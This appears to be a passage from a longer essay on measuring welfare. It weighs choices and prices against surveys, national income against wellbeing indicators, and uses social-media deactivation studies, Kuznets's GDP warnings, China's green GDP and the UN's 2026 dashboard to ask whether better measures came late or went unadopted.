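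A stronger remedy would, for example, require a housing department to survey tenants before and after they move, and cut its budget if their lives got worse. The department would then have a reason to choose tenants whose lives were likely to improve anyway, or to coach tenants on their answers. The government would need research to detect this, and much of that research could begin only once money depended on the survey.

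## The view that choices and prices measure welfare well enough

A housing department worried about coached survey answers could instead give each tenant a voucher and see where they moved. Tenants would have good reason to choose carefully because they would have to live in the flat they chose, and the department would not have to decide what makes a home good. People who trust choices and prices think such evidence has always been good enough, so they see little lag to explain.

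### The case for choices and prices

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no planner could gather the knowledge needed to run an economy well. That knowledge is scattered among millions of people, and much of it concerns a particular time and place, such as an idle machine or a half-empty ship. Statisticians lose these details because they have to lump unlike things together. Planners can't gather full knowledge of what people want either, since only the people themselves know how much each of their aims matters to them.

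In Hayek's example, the price of tin rises because a source of supply has disappeared or someone has found a profitable new use for the metal. Everyone who uses tin then has a reason to use less of it or switch to a substitute, whose price may rise too. Tens of thousands of people adjust, and hardly any of them need to know what happened. A committee trying to allocate tin would have to ask each manufacturer how badly it needed the metal, and each would have a reason to exaggerate.

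Choices are harder to fake than talk because a false choice leaves the chooser with something they want less. *Contingent Valuation* (Carson and Hanemann, 2005) recounts a related argument that Paul Samuelson made in 1954 about goods that people can only have in common, such as clean air. He thought that each person would selfishly understate their interest in such a good, and that questionnaires wouldn't solve the problem. He contrasted this with the "self-policing competitive pricing of private goods." Milton Friedman distrusted surveys because people may act sensibly without knowing how they do it, like an expert pool player who knows no physics. That is a better argument against asking people to explain their choices than against asking them how a choice turned out.

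Relying on choices also avoids having to settle what welfare is. Someone who cares most about achievement can spend money on piano lessons, and someone who cares most about pleasure can spend it on dinners. An official designing a wellbeing index has to decide how much achievement and pleasure should each count.

Finally, sellers have always had reasons to manipulate prices, yet prices still carry a lot of information. Most alternative measures have never been tested this way, so their good reputation may reflect how little has depended on them, as Campbell argued about the Chicago census.

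Hayek's argument explains how prices help people coordinate, but it gives only limited support to prices as a measure of welfare. A new use for tin raises its price in the same way whether the tin goes into hospital equipment or into a gadget that buyers regret within a week. Someone can therefore accept Hayek's account and still want a separate way to judge whether people's lives are going well.

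### How economists came to rely on choices

Economists originally wanted to measure more than choices. William Stanley Jevons built his *Theory of Political Economy* (1871) on pleasure and pain. He doubted that anyone could measure feelings directly, so he proposed to estimate them from their effects on what people buy and sell. Francis Edgeworth went further in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881) and imagined a "hedonimeter" that would continuously record a person's pleasure, so that pleasure could be added up across moments and people, but nobody could build one.

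In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), Arthur Pigou used money as the measure of welfare but still compared satisfaction between people. He argued that moving income from rich to poor would normally increase total satisfaction, because the poor would use it to meet more urgent wants. In 1932 Lionel Robbins objected that an economist can observe that one person would pay more than another for a loaf of bread, but cannot observe whose satisfaction is greater. He accepted that people make such comparisons all the time, but thought they rested on value judgements that economics could not supply.

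Samuelson went further in 1938 and tried to remove satisfaction from the theory of demand, replacing it with a test of consistency. If a shopper buys basket A when basket B costs no more, the shopper shouldn't buy B at another time when A is affordable. An economist can check this against purchase records without assuming anything about feelings. Samuelson began calling this "revealed preference" in the 1940s.

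Passing the test doesn't show that the choices are good for the person, since someone who buys the same cigarettes every day would pass. Economists added the welfare claim as a further assumption. They had given up on measuring satisfaction because they couldn't observe it, not because anyone had compared choices with welfare and found that they matched. This is evidence against the claim that economists already knew choices were an adequate measure, though they may have been.

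### A small example of consumer surplus

A price alone doesn't show how much a buyer gains, so economists use consumer surplus, the most the buyer would have paid minus the price. Heymann, Vasile and Rohde (2022) propose in *Welfare-Optimized Recommender Systems* that online shops recommend products to maximize this surplus plus the seller's revenue.

Suppose five neighbours would pay at most $20, $16, $12, $8 and $4 for a swim at a private pool, and each swim costs the owner $6.

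| Price | Swims | Total spending | Swimmers' surplus | Owner's profit | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 3 | $30 | $18 | $12 | $30 |
| $7 | 4 | $28 | $28 | $4 | $32 |
| Free | 5 | $0 | $60 | −$30 | $30 |

When the price falls from $10 to $7, total spending falls but the total gain, or surplus, rises because a fourth neighbour can now swim. National income roughly measures total spending, so it can fall when surplus rises. Making the swim free lowers the surplus, because the fifth swim costs $6 to provide and is worth only $4 to the swimmer.

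Surplus can reveal improvements that sales figures miss. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) cites a large field experiment in which personalized rankings produced substantially more surplus than a bestseller list, though some people gained much more than others. Free services such as Facebook have no sales to record, so economists ask how much people would want to be paid to give them up.

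### Unequal incomes and unpriced harms

The neighbour who would pay only $4 for a swim might be poor and arthritic, and the swim might be the best hour of her week. Measured by surplus, her swim is worth a fifth as much as that of the neighbour who would pay $20, even if that neighbour is rich and only slightly bored.

Economists usually reply that the size of the total gain and its distribution are separate questions. Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks argued in 1939 that a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, and governments can use taxes to redistribute the gains. But the test doesn't require anyone to pay the compensation. An economist could instead give extra weight to a poor person's dollars, but would then have to decide how much more a dollar means to a poor person than to a rich one, which is the comparison that Robbins excluded.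 Purchases can't settle it, because they only show how each person ranks her own options.

Pigou's objection concerns people who take no part in the sale. If a factory's smoke dirties the neighbourhood's washing, neither the factory nor its customers pay for the extra laundry, so the price of its goods leaves out part of their cost. Pigou proposed a tax equal to the harm, and Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that the people affected could sometimes solve the problem by bargaining. Defenders of prices can therefore say that the remedy is to supply the missing price. But an official who sets the tax has to know what clean air is worth, and clean air has no market price.

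### Contingent valuation as a test case

In contingent valuation, researchers describe a change, such as cleaner air over a valley, explain how people would pay for it, and ask how much they would pay. The economist Paul Portney dates the first published reference to 1947, when Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup wrote about the benefits of preventing soil erosion. Carson and Hanemann point to an earlier proposal, made by Howard Bowen in 1943, to use polls to value things like a more beautiful landscape.

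The date of the first application is also uncertain. The OECD credits Robert Davis, whose 1963 Harvard dissertation valued outdoor recreation in the Maine woods. But Carson and Hanemann describe a 1958 survey by Audience Research, a marketing firm that worked for the US National Park Service, on willingness to pay for national parks.

Davis asked visitors whether they would still have come if the trip had cost a certain amount more, and raised the figure until they said no. He and Jack Knetsch later found that the results were similar to an estimate based on how far people had travelled. *Constructing markets* (Banzhaf, 2016) traces the demand for such figures to the late 1940s, when political pressure forced economists who assessed dams to include the value of recreation. Most of the economists consulted said this was impossible because recreation was too spiritual to put a price on.

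The method had some official standing before the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska in March 1989, though people often trace its standing to the spill. Banzhaf describes a series of earlier regulatory actions that encouraged US agencies to use it. The Interior Department's 1986 rules on damage to natural resources under Superfund, the hazardous waste law, explicitly recognize the method (Breedlove 1999, *Natural Resources*).

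The spill increased the money at stake. Many people who would never visit Alaska cared about its coast, and a survey was the only way to put a figure on their loss. Exxon funded a large body of research that criticized the method. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 then required new rules for assessing damage, and the government asked a panel led by the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow for advice. In January 1993, the panel concluded that good surveys could be reliable enough for a court to use as a starting point (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*).

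The critics had some evidence. Economic theory predicted that people would demand only a little more to give something up than they would pay to get it, but in surveys the difference was often large. This might have been due to poor surveys, a flaw in the method, or a flaw in the theory of how people choose. Knetsch and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman came to favour the last explanation. The method became unfashionable in leading economics departments, but a 2011 bibliography lists over 7,500 studies and papers on it from more than 130 countries.

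These dates count against the view that failure has to come first. Bowen and Ciriacy-Wantrup made their proposals more than 40 years before the spill, and usable figures existed by 1963 at the latest. Demand for recreation figures began in the late 1940s, so the invention lag was 10 to 15 years. The Interior Department then took more than 20 years to accept the method. That delay and Exxon's campaign both fit the view that better measures existed but were not adopted.

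Those who trust prices can argue that the anomalies justified some of the delay, but there was still a problem to fix, because the survey method exists to value things that have no price. Its practitioners also deferred to prices. Banzhaf quotes a 1986 review that judged a survey by how closely it matched what a market would have produced. By that standard, a survey could not improve on a market, even where the market itself was flawed.

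### An impulsive self and a reflective self

People sometimes regret their choices even when they alone bear the consequences. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly eats a whole bowl of crisps. A kind host who judged by behaviour would refill the bowl, although the guest might want it taken away. Refilling it might have been right if the bowl had held salad.

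In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, each user of a platform has two selves. The reflective self wants to watch for a while and then do something else. The impulsive self reacts only to the latest item, and if it likes that item, the user goes on to the next one without thinking. The reflective self can end the visit only when the impulsive self isn't interested. In this model, only the reflective self's gains and losses count as welfare.

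Four quantities determine the result. The average value of an item to the reflective self is v, and the value of the time it takes is W. After each item the reflective self still wants more with probability q, and the impulsive self insists on another with probability p, which they call "moreishness". The average length of a visit and the user's average welfare from it are then:

- length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
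- welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the items the reflective self wanted, and the second covers the extra ones. Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9, so the reflective self wants 10 videos on average and gains half a point from each. If the platform makes its videos more moreish but no better, visits change as follows.

| Moreishness (p) | Average videos per visit | Average welfare per visit |
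|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 11 | 4 |
| 4/5 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
| Above 5/6 | 0 | 0 |

Engagement is highest at the point where the user gains nothing. Any further increase makes the user quit, because the reflective self decides whether to visit at all and can foresee that the visit would leave the user worse off. The platform sees use rise steadily and then suddenly stop. It could also have reached an average of 15 videos by making them interesting for longer. With p at 0 and q at 14/15, a visit of the same average length would be worth 7.5 points. The platform can't tell from session length whether a visit was worth 7.5 points or nothing.

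Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants its users to be happy, so the problem comes from the measure, not greed. They also don't treat every moreish item as bad. If moreish videos are also better, raising p can help users up to a point before it starts to harm them.

Revealed preference still supports a limited conclusion in the model. Welfare never falls below zero, so a user's decision to use the platform shows that it does them no harm on balance. But more use doesn't imply more benefit. Even the first conclusion depends on users knowing roughly how their visits will turn out, and some will be too optimistic. It is also debatable which of the user's selves should judge the outcome. A hedonist might side with the impulsive self if the extra videos were fun and the regret was brief.

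### Paying people to leave Facebook and Instagram

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019) compared what people would accept to give up Facebook with how they felt without it. In 2018 the researchers recruited 2,743 US users and asked how much they would want for deactivating their accounts for four weeks. The offer didn't depend on the answer, and people who had asked for more than the offer didn't get the deal, so nobody could gain by naming a false amount. After weighting to match US Facebook users, the median was $100 and the mean $180. Multiplied by 172 million US users, the mean implies a consumer surplus of $31 billion for the four weeks.

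The researchers then took the 61% of participants who had asked for less than $102 and paid a random group of them to deactivate. An index of the group's wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations relative to the others, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. About 80% of the group said the break had been good for them. Some weeks after it ended, the group was using the Facebook app 22% less than the others.

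So people demanded a lot of money to give up something that made them feel slightly worse. One explanation is that they had misjudged Facebook. Taking a break reduced the amount they wanted for giving it up for a second month by up to 14%, relative to people who had not taken one. This is evidence of a small mistake, and most of the surplus remains after correcting for it.

Another explanation is that people want more from Facebook than a good mood. Those who left knew 0.19 standard deviations less about the news, and someone might reasonably accept a slightly worse mood in return for being better informed. In that case, a preference theorist would trust the price, while a hedonist would trust the survey. Allcott and colleagues say it isn't clear which should take priority. The two results also describe different people, because those who valued Facebook most did not take part in the wellbeing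 test.

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger study, run before the 2020 US election in partnership with Meta, which owns both platforms. It analysed 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers offered 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for the first week only. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram, though the Instagram result was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of outcomes tested. The average effect was equivalent to about 4% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes".

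We can probably learn little from either study about life without social media. In the later one, people who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, and those who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of it on other apps. Fewer than 1% of those invited completed the experiment, and every participant had agreed to leave for $25 a week or less. In both studies, participants left while most of their friends stayed, so the results don't show what people would choose if they could all leave together.

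### Products that users wish did not exist

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues put that choice to more than 1,000 US college students in 2023. They used the same kind of payment scheme and asked about three ways of giving up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The table shows current users' average answers.

| Who deactivates | TikTok | Instagram |
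|---|---|---|
| Only the student | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| The student, after the other participants on campus have been offered money to do so | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| All participants on campus, including the student | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The standard measure therefore shows a large benefit from each app, while the last row shows a loss. To see how both can be true, suppose that a student's welfare is 0 if nobody on campus has the app, −50 if everyone has it but her, and −10 if she has it too. She would have to be paid 40 to quit while everyone else stayed, so an economist would record a surplus of 40. But she is 10 worse off than if nobody had the app, even if she is neither impulsive nor mistaken.

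A company could exploit the difference, so consumer surplus is also open to Goodhart's law. If the company made non-users feel more excluded, so that leaving by herself put her at −70, her recorded surplus would rise to 60 without any benefit to her. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that Apple's green bubbles, which mark messages from people without iPhones, may work like this. The bubbles may sell phones by making it embarrassing not to have one.

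The students still placed a large positive value on navigation apps, which the researchers included for comparison, even when everyone would lose them. This makes it less likely that the students simply disliked technology companies or enjoyed the idea of a collective break. But the sample was young and disproportionately female, and only about half of those who began the surveys chose to take part in the deactivation study. The collective deactivation would go ahead only if two-thirds of students at a university signed up, and participants in the Instagram survey put the chance of that at about 45%.

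The evidence that users wish the product didn't exist is stronger for Instagram than for TikTok. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, reports that 57% of Instagram users said they would prefer a world without Instagram, while only 33% of TikTok users said the same about TikTok. Yet 60% of TikTok users would have paid for everyone to leave for four weeks. Some of them may have wanted a month's break rather than a permanent end to TikTok.

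Defenders of choice can fairly reply that this is another of Pigou's unpriced harms, and that the researchers discovered it by offering people choices involving money. The experiment gives no reason to trust what people say over what they choose. But a choice shows only how someone ranks the options on offer, and an app store doesn't let anyone choose for everyone to leave an app.

Economists could have asked about that option much earlier, since the payment scheme dates from 1964. Allcott and colleagues had warned in their Facebook study that valuations might be quite different if people's friends left too. Bursztyn and colleagues point to a habit that helps explain the delay. Economists who model such products usually assume that non-users' welfare is zero, however many other people use the product. This assumption rules out a trap before anyone collects data.

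## National income: whether the warnings or the failures came first

Economists who compile national income also make assumptions before they collect any data, but Simon Kuznets at least published his. He directed the first official estimates for the United States, which reached the Senate in January 1934. In them he explained what his total left out and warned readers against inferring welfare from it. His warning doesn't show that better measures existed and went unadopted, and it was narrower than the version people usually quote.

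### What GDP adds up and leaves out

GDP adds up spending on the finished goods and services a country produces. The sum is household consumption, investment, government purchases and exports, minus imports. A loaf of bread counts, but the flour the baker bought does not separately, because the price of the loaf already covers it. Statisticians use market prices where they can and value services such as state schools mainly at what they cost to run.

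Gross national product (GNP), which the United States used as its main figure until 1991, counts what a country's residents and firms produce, wherever they produce it. National income, as Kuznets defined it, subtracts the wear on buildings and machines from that total.

National income measures such as GDP leave out leisure, most unpaid work at home and most of the harm done by pollution. If a father gives up his job to look after his daughter and stops paying a nursery, GDP falls by the value of both his work and the nursery's, even if the family is happier. GDP also doesn't show who receives the income.

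### The warning in the 1934 report

The Senate wanted to know how much damage the Depression had done. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020), Senator Robert La Follette thought higher federal spending was a key to recovery, but the government lacked the information to decide where to spend it. Kuznets reported in *National Income, 1929-32* that income paid out to individuals had fallen by 40% in three years, from $81 billion to $49 billion. Prices had fallen too, so the loss of purchasing power may have been nearer 25%.

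He acknowledged that the work of housewives in 30 million families must have been worth a large sum, but he left it out because it belonged to family life and nobody had a reliable way to value it. He also recognized that the omissions made the fall in production look somewhat worse than it was. As the market economy shrank, families had begun to do more for themselves and more people were living on odd jobs, which the figures largely missed.

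In a section on "uses and abuses", Kuznets warned that an exact number can make the thing it measures seem simpler than it is. One abuse was to conclude from a 30% fall in real national income that welfare had also fallen by 30%. Another was to assume that a country with twice the income of its neighbour was twice as well off.

Kuznets's best-known sentence comes from the same section. The United Nations' *Counting What Counts* (2026) quotes him as saying that a nation's welfare can scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income, but omits the words that follow in the original, "as defined above".

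Those three words matter because on the previous page Kuznets had recommended using his figures to judge welfare. He called income paid out per person, corrected for prices, "illuminating of movements in the nation's economic welfare", provided that readers kept the definition in mind. The definition mainly covered work whose results reached a market, and it valued those results at market prices. Those prices partly reflect who has money, so a servant's work is likely to count for more in a country with a rich upper class than the same work in a more equal one.

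A different definition of national income could correct some of this, but two of Kuznets's objections would remain. Measuring economic welfare adequately requires knowing how income is distributed, and no measure of income reflects how hard or unpleasant it was to earn. So the qualifier softens his warning without removing it. He thought national income was evidence about welfare but a poor substitute for measuring it.

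Kuznets had made similar points before the official figures existed. Philipp Lepenies's *"National Income" in the Encyclopaedia Of the Social Sciences* describes an entry Kuznets wrote for that encyclopaedia in 1933. One of the meanings Kuznets gave to national income was "income enjoyed", all the feelings a person has as a producer and consumer, but he set it aside because nobody could measure it. He spent almost half of the entry on how income is distributed.

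Kuznets could work out what was wrong with national income from its definition, without seeing anyone try to maximize it. This counts against the claim that a measure has to fail before anyone can criticize it. But he had no figure for what national income left out.

### How war planning settled what to count

In a 1937 comment on Copeland's *Concepts of National Income*, Kuznets went beyond his earlier warning and called for estimates that would subtract all spending on armaments, most advertising, and much of finance and speculation. Perhaps most important, they would subtract the costs of city life, such as subways and expensive housing. He saw these as costs of making a living, much like a firm's business expenses. Economists later called them "regrettable necessities".

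Suppose a worker moves from a village to a city, where she produces $8,000 a year more but spends $5,000 a year more on rent and train fares. The usual accounts record a gain of $8,000, while Kuznets would have subtracted the extra expenses and recorded $3,000. If the government then spent $10 million on tanks, that would add $10 million to the usual accounts but nothing to his.

The war made military production the main concern. In January 1942 President Roosevelt proposed defence spending of $56 billion for 1943. Many analysts subtracted this from an expected national income of $110 billion, which left $54 billion for everything else. The same subtraction for 1941 left $81 billion, so it seemed that civilian use would have to fall by a third.

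Milton Gilbert, who ran the Commerce Department's estimates, objected that the analysts were comparing a defence budget in market prices with a national income figure that left out two items (Kane, 2012, *Measures and Motivations*). These were business taxes, which the government could spend on the war, and the cost of replacing worn-out machines, which firms could put off. Gilbert's department therefore estimated GNP, which included both. It calculated that 42% of the extra war output could come from more workers, longer hours and higher productivity, and 48% from cutting investment and durable goods such as cars. Only about 10% would have to come from everyday consumption and civilian government. These estimates made the war programme look much more affordable. The department presented an early set of GNP estimates as "particularly relevant for problems of war production and war finance"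 (reprinted in Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2020).

Kuznets and Gilbert disagreed about what makes something a final product. Kane attributes this technical dispute to a deeper one over what growth means and why anyone should measure it. Kuznets wanted to sort purchases by their use. Some government services help businesses produce, so he treated them as a cost of production, like the flour a baker buys. He argued that if everything the government bought counted as final, public spending would raise measured growth whether or not it benefited anyone. Gilbert sorted purchases by buyer and counted anything a household or government bought as final, so accountants didn't have to decide which purchases people would rather not have needed.

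Gilbert's objection was reasonable. Train fares are a regrettable necessity for someone who hates commuting, but so is heating in a cold country, and it isn't obvious which other expenses qualify. Kuznets accepted that his criterion was subjective, but answered that every total involves such a choice. *Concept of National Income* (Kuznets, Epstein and Jenks, 1941) accordingly describes national income as "an appraisal notion".

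*The Impolitic Wisdom of Simon Kuznets* quotes Diane Coyle's explanation for his defeat: "Welfare was a peacetime luxury." That fits 1942 better than 1948, when Kuznets attacked the department's new accounts in print and lost again. By then officials feared a return to the unemployment of the 1930s, and the Employment Act of 1946 had made them responsible for preventing it. GNP suited that job because it included weapons, and a total that left them out couldn't show whether weapons factories were keeping people in work.

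The department chose between two designs for its accounts, and it had good reasons for its choice. The design it rejected was meant to measure welfare, but nobody had yet produced figures for it. Over the following decades, Kane notes, the department mostly explained its accounts and made them faster and more detailed. It did little to develop the welfare design. Part of the apparent lag in inventing a welfare measure may therefore have resulted from the department's choice.

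### When growth became a target

Until about 1960, Western governments used GNP mainly to keep the economy stable. Governments then made growth a goal and set numerical targets for it. Japan announced in 1960 that it would double its national income in ten years. In 1961 the members of the new OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted a joint target of 50% growth over the decade, and Britain soon aimed for 4% a year.

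A democratic government that misses such a target may lose votes, but its ministers don't usually compile the figures. The pressure is much stronger when an official's career depends on a number that his subordinates produce. Local leaders in China were in this position from the 1980s. Provinces, cities and counties set growth targets, often higher than those of the level above, and local statisticians answered to the local leaders.

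Li and Zhou (2005), in *Political Turnover and Economic Performance*, studied the careers of China's provincial leaders from 1979 to 1995 and found that faster growth made promotion more likely and dismissal less likely. In *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party*, however, Shih, Adolph and Liu (2012) found that connections affected rank within the party's Central Committee but growth did not. The reward for growth may have been weaker at the top than lower down. Officials could also have pursued growth because they believed it would help their careers, whether or not it did.

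The local figures were too high. For years the provinces' GDPs added up to more than China's national GDP. From the mid-2000s, national statisticians marked the local reports down by an average of about 5% of GDP. In *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested whether these corrections were enough. They re-estimated output from value-added tax receipts, which are harder to inflate because the tax has to be paid. They concluded that the corrections were too small after 2008, and that true growth was nearly two percentage points a year below the official rate. In 2018 a district of Tianjin admitted overstating its GDP and cut its reported figure for 2016 by a third.

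Satellite images provide another check on reported growth, because richer places are brighter at night and statisticians can't alter the readings. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), Martínez compared night lights with reported growth across countries. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies, and he estimated that autocracies exaggerated their growth by about 35%. On that estimate, an autocracy that grew by 4% would report 5.4%.

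Neither method is decisive. Tax receipts also change when tax rules or their enforcement change, and the link between light and output may differ from country to country. In *China's GDP Growth May Be Understated*, Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin (2017) also used night lights but came to the opposite conclusion.

Kuznets's criticism applies to growth that really happened, such as when a steel mill meets its target and pollutes the air, so inflated figures also don't prove him right. They make GDP a less accurate measure of output, which an honest auditor could correct without any theory of welfare. China moved in this direction in 2019, when the national statistics bureau took over the calculation of provincial GDP.

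In 2004 China's environmental agency and its statistics bureau began work on a "green GDP" that would subtract the cost of environmental damage. Their first results, published in 2006, put the cost of pollution in 2004 at 512 billion yuan, about 3% of GDP, though they left out many kinds of damage. The measure would have made some provinces look much worse than others, and several objected. The agencies never released the next year's full results. The environment ministry revived the project in 2015, but green GDP has not replaced ordinary GDP.

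This is one of the clearest cases of an adoption lag. The agencies produced a usable figure within about two years, and people who stood to lose from it helped stop it. The figure threatened the rankings, which local leaders cared about, even though a 3% deduction would hardly have changed anyone's picture of the Chinese economy as a whole.

### What prompted the alternatives

William Nordhaus and James Tobin published the first well-known attempt to quantify something like Kuznets's proposal in *Is Growth Obsolete?* (1972). Critics had begun to argue that growth was ruining the environment, and Kane thinks this concern helped reopen the old debate. Nordhaus and Tobin started with consumption and subtracted regrettable necessities, such as defence and commuting, and an estimate of how much people disliked living in crowded cities. They then added the value of leisure and unpaid work.

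On their preferred figures, welfare per person grew by about 1% a year between 1929 and 1965, compared with 1.7% for the conventional measure. They concluded that the progress in the official accounts was real but smaller than it seemed. But leisure and unpaid work made up most of their total, so the result depended heavily on how they valued an hour of free time in 1965 compared with one in 1929. Assuming that the value of an hour stayed constant gives a much lower growth rate than assuming that it rose with wages.

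Their result gave governments little reason to hurry to adopt a new measure, because welfare had risen along with GNP, only more slowly. The case would have been urgent if welfare had fallen while GNP rose.

The Human Development Index, which the UN Development Programme launched in 1990, combines life expectancy, education and income. The economist Mahbub ul Haq created it because he thought development policy had become too concerned with growth. He wanted a single number as crude as GNP because he expected people to ignore anything more complicated. The index gives its three parts equal weight, an approach that the United Nations group calls transparent and easy to communicate but "essentially arbitrary". Journalists report the rankings every year, yet the World Bank still uses national income per person to decide which countries qualify for its cheapest loans.

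In early 2008, President Nicolas Sarkozy of France set up the next big effort, a commission led by Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi. Its 2009 report recommended that statisticians pay less attention to production and more to people's wellbeing. Sarkozy had appointed the commission several months before the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, so the collapse did not prompt it, but the financial crisis drew attention to the report, which came out a year after the collapse, and added some arguments for its recommendations.

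Both failures and warnings prompted these efforts. Environmental damage was a real failure that came before the 1972 measure. The index of 1990 and the commission of 2008 owed more to long-standing complaints, some of which Kuznets would have recognized.

### The 31 indicators of 2026

In 2024 the UN's member states asked for a short list of indicators that would go beyond GDP. The secretary-general appointed a group of experts in May 2025, and the group proposed a dashboard of 31 indicators. *Counting what counts*, a web page from the UN's trade and development body (UNCTAD), dates the group's report to 4 May 2026.

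| Part of the dashboard | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Peace, human rights and respect for the planet | 5 | Deaths in conflict, greenhouse gas emissions |
| Current wellbeing | 14 | Disposable income, healthy life expectancy, loneliness, life satisfaction |
| Equity and inclusion | 6 | Poverty, the wealth share of the richest 1% |
| Sustainability and resilience | 6 | Trust in other people, environmental assets |

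Close to half of the indicators come from the Sustainable Development Goals, which UN members already report on, so most countries can begin without new surveys. The UN group preferred indicators with agreed methods and wide coverage. It also left out causes of progress, such as research, so that the list would cover only outcomes.

The group mainly argues that output and people's experience have diverged. World output shrank in only two years between 1980 and 2025, yet people have become more anxious about work, health and the environment, and trust in governments has declined. In North America, healthy life expectancy stopped rising in the early 2010s and began to fall before the COVID-19 pandemic, although GDP kept growing. In Eastern Africa, GDP per person grew while biodiversity declined.

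These examples show that GDP can rise while something else gets worse. They are weaker evidence that governments went wrong by relying on GDP. Trust can fall for many reasons, and American officials had yearly counts of drug overdose deaths throughout their rise. A comparison of two similar countries would be more convincing if it showed that the one using a wider set of measures responded sooner.

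The United Nations group acknowledges that dashboards have problems too. If health improves while safety gets worse, a dashboard can't show whether the country is better off. Several of the indicators are published two to four years late, whereas GDP comes out every quarter. Some of the people the group consulted warned that too much complexity would leave GDP as the default.

A long list of indicators also makes it easier to avoid blame than a single number does. If each of 31 indicators had an even chance of improving in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that none would improve would be about one in two billion. A minister could therefore almost always point to an improvement.

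The group recommended developing a few headline figures for this reason, but its members could not agree on any. One option was to adjust average household income for inequality. The group did not specify a formula, and the choice of formula can change which country ranks higher. The following example compares two invented countries using the Gini index of inequality, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same income to 1 when one person has all of it. In this example, the reference level, at which income needs no adjustment, is 0.36.

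| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Average income | $30,000 | $27,000 |
| Gini index | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Income with a full adjustment for inequality | $28,125 | $30,375 |
| Income with half the weight on inequality | $29,268 | $28,317 |

The full adjustment multiplies income by (1 − Gini) and divides it by (1 − the reference Gini). The last row shows the same calculation with half the Gini. A has the higher income before adjustment, B has the higher income after the full adjustment, and A is ahead again if inequality counts half as much. Data can't settle how much inequality should count. The second option adds penalties for poor health or a poor environment, so someone has to choose more weights.

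None of this binds any government. The group wanted countries to use the indicators in their budgets, and international bodies to use them to classify countries and allocate aid. Either change would count as adoption. When the report came out, the member states had not begun negotiating over it, and UNCTAD presents the report as the start of a longer process.

### The case for keeping GDP

Defenders of GDP can say that its critics fault it for not measuring something it wasn't designed to measure. Prime Economics' *Origins of National Income* distinguishes GDP's use in managing the economy from its misuse as a measure of wellbeing. Suppose output falls by £100 billion in a recession, and each extra pound of public spending eventually raises output by £2.50, a figure close to one that John Maynard Keynes derived from Kuznets's statistics. The government then needs to spend £40 billion to make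 up the loss. Most later estimates of that effect are much smaller, which would make the necessary spending larger. Either way, officials need national accounts to do the calculation, and a dashboard of 31 indicators wouldn't help them with it.

The stronger defence of GDP is that it tracks welfare fairly well, even though nobody designed it to. People in richer countries live longer, lose fewer children and get more schooling. The United Nations group agrees that growth has contributed to all three by paying for health systems, schools and infrastructure.

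In *The Changing Relation between Mortality and Level of Economic Development* (1975), the demographer Samuel Preston compared national income with life expectancy in the 1930s and the 1960s. People in richer countries lived longer in both periods, but at any given income, life expectancy was higher in the 1960s. He estimated that rising incomes explained only 10 to 25% of the worldwide gain in life expectancy. Most of the gain came from things countries could have without becoming richer, such as vaccines and insecticides. A government that judged health by GDP would have missed most of the improvement and much of what caused it.

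Jones and Klenow (2016), in *Beyond GDP?*, combined consumption, leisure, inequality and life expectancy into a single welfare index. A country's score is the share of American consumption at which a person would be equally willing to live a randomly chosen life in the United States or in that country. Across countries, the index had a correlation of about 0.98 with GDP per person, so a better measure seems to have little to add.

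But a correlation across the whole world mostly reflects the enormous gap between rich and poor countries. In the mid-2000s France had about 67% of American GDP per person but about 92% of American welfare on the index, because the French lived longer, worked less and had more equal incomes. The city council faced the same problem with its top-scoring youth programmes, since a proxy that is excellent for telling good from bad can still be poor at ranking the good ones.

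The index also depends on how its components are weighted, so someone who cared little for leisure would put France lower. It has never been under the pressure that Chinese officials put on GDP. Separately, surveys of life satisfaction cast doubt on whether growth makes people in rich countries any happier.

### What the dates support

| Event | National income |
|---|---|
| Someone states the gap | 1933: Kuznets's encyclopaedia entry |
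| The proxy comes under pressure | 1961: the OECD's growth target |
| Someone devises a usable alternative | 1972: Nordhaus and Tobin |
| Someone collects it routinely | 1990: the Human Development Index |
| It governs decisions | Not yet, in most countries |

The invention lag on these dates is 11 years, or 26 if counted from 1946, when the US government took responsibility for employment. The adoption lag is at least 54 years and still growing, so most of the delay came after a usable figure existed. The warning also came nearly three decades before the growth target. Both facts, along with the fate of green GDP, favour the view that better measures existed but were not adopted.

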